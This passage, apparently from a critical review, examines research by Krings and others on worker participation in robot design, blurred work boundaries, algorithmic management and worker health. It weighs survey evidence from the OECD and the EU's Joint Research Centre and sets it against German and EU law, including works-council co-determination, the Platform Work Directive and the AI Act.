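The timing of worker participation matters most. Experts told Moniz and Krings that firms choose how to organise the work before they adopt a robotic system, which can then limit what they can change. Consulting workers after delivery may improve the screen layout but not the division of labour. Participation also needs support from management. Ittermann et al. (2016), in *Social Manufacturing and Logistics*, list new leadership styles and broad training alongside participatory design as conditions for humane industrial work. Hirsch-Kreinsen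 reports that managers often resist far-reaching changes to the hierarchy, so senior management may have to order schemes that give lower-level staff more power.

Krings acknowledges that the process is laborious but doesn't estimate how much time and work it takes. Workers have to spend hours away from production, engineers have to revise their plans, and the system may start later. This is hardest for small firms. Moniz and Krings note that for many tasks in such firms, programming a robot already takes more effort than it is worth.

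Moniz and Krings write that "preliminary results" confirm a positive correlation between participatory approaches and performance. They give no data for this: no number of workplaces, no measure of participation or performance, and no figure for the correlation. The sentences that follow describe the technical flexibility of modern equipment instead. Even a well-documented correlation would be hard to interpret, since successful firms with skilled staff may be more willing to involve them. Hirsch-Kreinsen considers employee involvement important for getting people to accept a new system, but he doesn't compare firms that involved their workers with firms that did not.

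The case for participation therefore rests mostly on what workers know. The seamstresses and the sheet-metal specialist knew things the planners didn't, and Pfeiffer describes assembly workers' neglected role in innovation and organisational learning. A firm could quite plausibly avoid expensive mistakes by asking such people early. The trials with the prototype robot are a reason not to expect too much, however, because that project was meant to be user-centred and still had problems with usability and acceptance.

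Better design methods also can't remove a conflict of interest between workers and the firm. When workers explain to engineers how they do a job, they help build a tool that suits them, but they also supply the knowledge the firm needs to automate the job. Moniz and Krings want operators to "teach" robots simple tasks without losing their own skills, but a firm under pressure to cut costs may not respect that limit. Workers who fear for their jobs have good reason to keep quiet unless the firm first makes a commitment on jobs, which a works council can negotiate better than an individual operator on a design team.

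## Work pressure, algorithmic control and health

Workers who keep their jobs and skills can still become ill from the way their employer organises the work. In her 2026 preprint, Krings argues that digital work brings a new kind of health risk, mostly psychological, and she blames two changes. One is the erosion of work boundaries (*Entgrenzung*), in which the limits of time, place and content that used to separate work from the rest of life weaken. The other is algorithmic work control, in which software assigns, paces, records and evaluates work.

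Krings thinks the strain has become more widespread, more intense and harder to escape, but she doesn't claim that the illnesses themselves are new. Assembly lines wore people down long before the computer, and she notes that researchers were already describing digital stress in the 1980s. Her point about escape fits office workers who take work home on their phones better than warehouse workers who leave their scanners at work.

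### When work has no clear end

Email, video calls and mobile phones let people work almost anywhere, at almost any time. Over the same period, employers made them more responsible for organising their own work. Krings argues that these changes together led many employees to extend their working day into evenings, weekends and holidays.

Much of the pressure comes from managing workers by results. A firm might tell a software developer to deliver a new feature by the end of the month and leave the rest to her. If the job is bigger than planned, she will decide to work on Sunday without being ordered to. In 1998 the sociologists G. Günter Voß and Hans Pongratz called this kind of worker a "labour entrepreneur" (*Arbeitskraftunternehmer*), someone who has to manage and market their own labour like a small business and arrange the rest of their life around it. They were thinking mainly of self-employed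 people in knowledge-intensive work. Krings believes that employers in many industries have since adopted the same form of control.

She adds that qualified employees who experience flexibility as freedom often don't notice the risk to their health, because they can't easily tell voluntary extra work from pressure. *Job Quality and Digitalisation* calls this an "autonomy paradox", in which autonomy feels like an obligation to work more.

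Her most specific health figures come from a survey of employees and freelancers in IT and media, which D. Siebecke and A. Lisakowski published in 2010. About two thirds of respondents reported muscle or skeletal problems, about half reported psychological problems and 40% reported digestive problems. The survey was part of the Pragdis project. According to CORDIS, the EU's research information service, the project involved researchers at the Technical University of Dortmund and received money from the European Social Fund.

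These figures are weak evidence for a new health risk. Krings gives neither the sample size nor comparable figures for other workers, and the largest age group was 41 to 50, an age at which back trouble is common. About half of the respondents also reported respiratory problems, which her theory does not predict. The survey may have counted fairly mild complaints, or people in poor health may have been more likely to take part.

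Money worries are another possible cause. Some respondents earned less than €1,000 a month after tax, and those who could plan their work better were less likely to feel frustrated or worry about paying their bills. Worrying about next month's rent could keep a freelancer awake regardless of how much she uses her phone. Krings acknowledges the survey's age but says that newer research supports its basic findings, citing only a 2021 book on platform work that she co-wrote.

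### More illness or more diagnoses?

Krings also cites Keupp and Dill, who wrote in 2010 that mental illnesses such as depression had increased significantly since 2000. Diagnoses can rise without more people being ill. People may have become more willing to talk to a doctor about depression, and doctors may now diagnose depression where they once diagnosed back pain. Even if more people are ill, work may not be the cause.

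The share of sick leave due to mental illness is even harder to interpret, because it can rise without any increase in mental illness. If leave for physical illness falls from 90 days to 60 while leave for mental illness stays at 10, the mental share rises from 10% to 14%. Something similar may have happened in Germany, where Krings says accidents and heavy labour have become less important, partly because firms moved production such as textiles abroad.

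Statistics can also miss illness. Keupp and Dill describe IT and communications as disproportionately affected by burnout. But CORDIS reports that insurers' figures made IT workers look among the healthiest people anywhere, and that the Dortmund researchers considered those figures deceptive. Both descriptions could be accurate if IT workers take little sick leave overall but much of it is for mental illness. Freelancers may also keep working while ill because they lose income when they stop.

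Researchers could distinguish a rise in illness from a rise in detection by asking comparable groups of people the same diagnostic questions every few years. Krings cites no study of this kind. Her claim that certain ways of working cause strain is plausible without one, but the rise in diagnoses adds little support for it.

### Software that sets the pace

Krings's discussion of algorithmic control relies mainly on Simon Schaupp's 2021 study of mail order, food delivery and manufacturing. In the systems he describes, software records each step of the work, evaluates it and sends the result directly to the worker. A packer might see that she is 8% slower than yesterday and speed up without a supervisor telling her to. Some of the couriers in the study had never met or spoken to their superiors.

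Schaupp found what he calls "self-optimisation stress" in all three industries. One works council member told him that "you know you're being monitored", and that the feeling never goes away. Krings considers this new because sociologists had mostly associated pressure to self-optimise with highly qualified employees, while most of the people Schaupp studied did manual work.

In a 2021 study by P. Schneider and colleagues, a truck driver says he used to be able to lie down for a few hours or have coffee with a friend, but now he has to be in Paris in ten hours to unload. Route-planning software leaves him little control over his time. Krings reports that such systems also bring work intensification, meaning more work or more demands in the same working time.

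The systems also reduce the value of experience. A driver who knows which roads are busy on Friday afternoons is worth less to a firm whose software chooses the route. Schneider and colleagues found that standardised systems let low-skilled and untrained staff do jobs that used to require experience. Schaupp adds that firms can then employ fewer people or move them more easily between workstations. Krings notes that some jobs in the same supply chain may demand more skill as a result.

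Interviews like these are useful for showing how a system could harm people. They show how a fixed arrival time prevents a rest, and a questionnaire might not have included a question about the nap. But like the nurse's remark about computer work, they can't show how common the problem is or how much of it the software causes, since customers may also have demanded tighter delivery times during the same years. The truck study wasn't designed to measure health either, so Krings infers the harm from the working conditions.

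The same technology can also help workers. Krings acknowledges that Schaupp recorded cases in which it made work easier. In *Datafizierung und Macht im Arbeitsprozess*, a qualitative study of power at work, Mader (2026) found that employees can use work-process data too. For example, a machine operator whose manager blames her for a delay could show that late deliveries of material caused it. Whether data gives workers power depends partly on whether they take part in collecting it or only have it collected about them.

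### Too much freedom or too much work?

Krings concludes that digital work gives some workers too much freedom, which turns into self-exploitation, and others too little, because software directs them. She says both groups no longer control the standards by which others judge their work.

That last point is the best part of the argument, because the developer can choose how to write the program but not how much the firm expects by the end of the month. "Too much freedom" therefore isn't quite her problem, and taking away her flexible hours would leave her with the same workload and fewer ways to cope with it.

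Krings's own evidence supports this reading. Hartwig and colleagues (2023) combined two German surveys and found that knowledge workers with more flexible, innovative and creative tasks worked more intensely but also had more freedom in how they worked. Krings accepts that this freedom partly made up for the intensity. She also acknowledges that many employees and unions in knowledge-intensive services value working from home, which can make it easier to combine a job with a family, though not everyone has the option.

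Other studies report mixed effects. BARMER, a German health insurer, found that 26% of employees felt nervous or stressed, partly because of digital technology, but also that flexible conditions could reduce exhaustion. According to EU Reporter, the European Trade Union Institute linked digitalisation to more predictable earnings and better career prospects, but also to less job security. In OECD surveys, workers and employers were generally very positive about AI's effect on performance and working conditions.

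The two problems can also affect the same person. *Online platform work in the European Union* covers 3,830 people in 15 countries who work for platforms entirely online, most of them highly educated and doing skilled professional work. They resemble Voß and Pongratz's labour entrepreneurs in having to find their own work, but software also monitors how many of them do it. Eurofound, the EU agency behind the survey, reports that three quarters experienced constant time tracking and half had their screens watched.

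### How common is algorithmic control?

Large surveys can show how common the problems in the interviews are. The OECD's *How widespread is algorithmic management in workplaces?* summarises a survey of over 6,000 mid-level managers in six countries. In Germany, 78% said their firm used at least one tool to instruct, monitor or evaluate workers, compared with 90% in the United States and 40% in Japan. Among managers whose firms used such tools, 27% thought workers' physical or mental health was inadequately protected, even though managers have less reason than workers to report such problems.

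Gonzalez Vazquez, Fernandez Macias and colleagues at the European Commission's Joint Research Centre (JRC) surveyed workers instead. For *Digital Monitoring, Algorithmic Management and the Platformisation of Work in Europe* (2025), they interviewed 70,316 people by telephone in all 27 EU countries. Employers digitally monitored the working hours of 37% of workers, while software set the schedules of 24% and allocated the tasks of 21%. These numbers are much lower than the OECD's because the OECD counts a firm if it uses any one of 15 tools, even if the tool affects few of its staff.

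The JRC team then looked at combinations of four practices: tracking workers' physical presence, monitoring their computer activity, giving them automated instructions and scoring them automatically. For each combination, the team compared workers' stress and autonomy with those of workers who use digital tools but face little or no such control. The table shows the differences, measured in standard deviations, after the team controlled for country, industry, occupation, income, age and several other factors.

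| Type of control | Share of EU workers | Stress | Autonomy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computer monitoring and automatic scoring, typical of offices | 9% | no clear difference | no clear difference |
| Physical tracking and automated instructions, typical of transport and industry | 7% | +0.08 | −0.11 |
| All four practices | 2% | +0.18 | −0.30 |

The pattern matches what the couriers and truck drivers said, but the differences are small. If stress follows a bell curve, a gap of 0.18 means that a worker under all four practices would report more stress than a comparable worker in about 55 of 100 random pairings, compared with 50 if there were no difference. Respondents also answered the survey only once, so it can't rule out that firms introduce more software where work is already stressful.

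The results fit Krings's account of manual work better than her claim that the new strain is everywhere. Only about one worker in eleven is in either of the two groups with more stress. Monitored office workers weren't more stressed, although their hours were slightly less flexible. The results don't refute her argument about the erosion of work boundaries, because a person can be constantly available without any software scoring them.

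A follow-up JRC paper, *Job quality and the platformisation of regular work* (2026), found that the harm was almost entirely confined to Central and Eastern Europe. In western EU countries, including those with widespread algorithmic management, job quality was generally no worse. The paper attributes this to labour market institutions that protect workers. Gonzalez Vazquez and colleagues had already noted that Germany has less physical tracking and automated instruction than its large manufacturing sector would suggest, and cited qualitative studies in which works councils limited such systems.

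The comparison of Poland and Germany is the closest so far to a test of Krings's theory, because similar technology had different results for workers under different institutions. It supports her view that how work is organised matters more than the technology, but weakens her warning about Germany, the country she mainly writes about. The comparison is limited because the two countries also differ in wages and types of factory, and the surveys can't show that firms use the same software in the same way.

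Most of this research predates the wide use of AI in management. A language model can assess every customer call, while a supervisor can listen to only a few a week. The German accident insurer VBG (2026) considers such fine-grained decisions about people one of the features of AI that can either help or harm mental health. If monitoring office work becomes this easy and thorough, the reassuring result for offices may no longer hold.

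### What the law already covers

Krings wants Germany to discuss a right to disconnect, which France has had since 2017, and to consider stronger co-determination and a duty to disclose how workplace algorithms assess people. She also wants firms to tackle the causes of stress, such as excessive workloads and poor management, instead of sending employees on courses to cope with it. Otherwise, she warns, people who fall ill may also blame themselves for failing to protect their health.

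France's right to disconnect is weaker than its name suggests. It requires firms with at least 50 employees to negotiate about availability and draw up a charter if the talks fail, but it sets no hours when employees may switch off their phones. Germany has no right under that name, but its Working Hours Act normally requires 11 hours of uninterrupted rest. On a strict reading, an employee who answers work emails at 11 p.m. shouldn't start again before 10 a.m. The problem is enforcement, and recent political debate has focused on loosening daily limits. According to ntv's *Bas-Entwurf* (2026), the governing coalition had agreed to abolish the eight-hour day, but the labour minister's June draft allowed exceptions only where unions and employers agree on them.

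Krings understates the co-determination rights that German works councils already have. She writes that they should have a say in how employers design control systems, not just be informed about them. Under section 87 of the Works Constitution Act, an employer already needs the works council's agreement to introduce and use technology that monitors employees' behaviour or performance. The courts apply this to any system capable of such monitoring, whatever the employer intends. If the two sides can't agree, a conciliation board decides. A works council can therefore insist, for instance, that a warehouse system show results only for whole teams.

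Many small firms have no works council, and freelancers can't normally turn to one. The co-determination right also covers monitoring more clearly than workload, so a council may stop the software from ranking packers and still have no say over how many parcels the firm expects them to pack. Extending co-determination to targets and staffing would address Krings's diagnosis more directly than the extension she proposes.

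The EU adopted the Platform Work Directive in October 2024. Under it, people whose work is directed and controlled by a platform are presumed to be employees unless the platform proves otherwise. Platforms must also explain their automated systems, keep humans in charge of important decisions and avoid using the software in ways that put undue pressure on workers. This comes close to the transparency Krings asks for, but it covers only a small part of the workforce.

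Member states had until 2 December 2026 to turn the directive into national law. According to Thoughts of European's *Zero for 27* (2026), it was not fully in force in any of them in mid-October. In early November, Bronowicka and Kocher reported in *Employees without Employers* (2026) that the Bundesrat, the chamber representing the German states, was still calling on the government to present a bill, so Germany was very unlikely to meet the deadline. Until a country passes its own law, a courier generally can't enforce the directive against a private platform.

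The German law probably won't help people in ordinary jobs either. DLA Piper's *Germany moves forward on transposing the Platform Work Directive (update)* (2026) reported in May that the government did not plan to extend the rules beyond platform work. The Joint Research Centre's *Digital monitoring, algorithmic management and the platformisation of work in the EU* (2025) argues that the policy debate should include regular employees under similar control. This makes sense because a warehouse worker who takes orders from an algorithm faces much the same pressure whether or not the employer is a platform.

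The EU's AI Act has banned most AI systems that infer employees' emotions since February 2025. It also classes AI as high-risk if employers use it to hire or dismiss people, to evaluate their performance or to allocate tasks based on their behaviour, and employers must tell workers before using such a system. The high-risk rules were due to start in August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them to December 2027 at the latest. Algorithmic management doesn't always use AI, as the OECD points out, and a simple program that counts parcels per hour can put a packer under as much pressure as an AI system can. Even in full force, the act would therefore not cover many of the systems Krings describes.

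Her proposal on prevention needs the least new legislation, because German employers already have to assess psychological strain at work and take measures against it, and works councils have a say in how they do this. A haulage firm that took this duty seriously would ask drivers whether the planned routes leave time to rest, and change any that don't.
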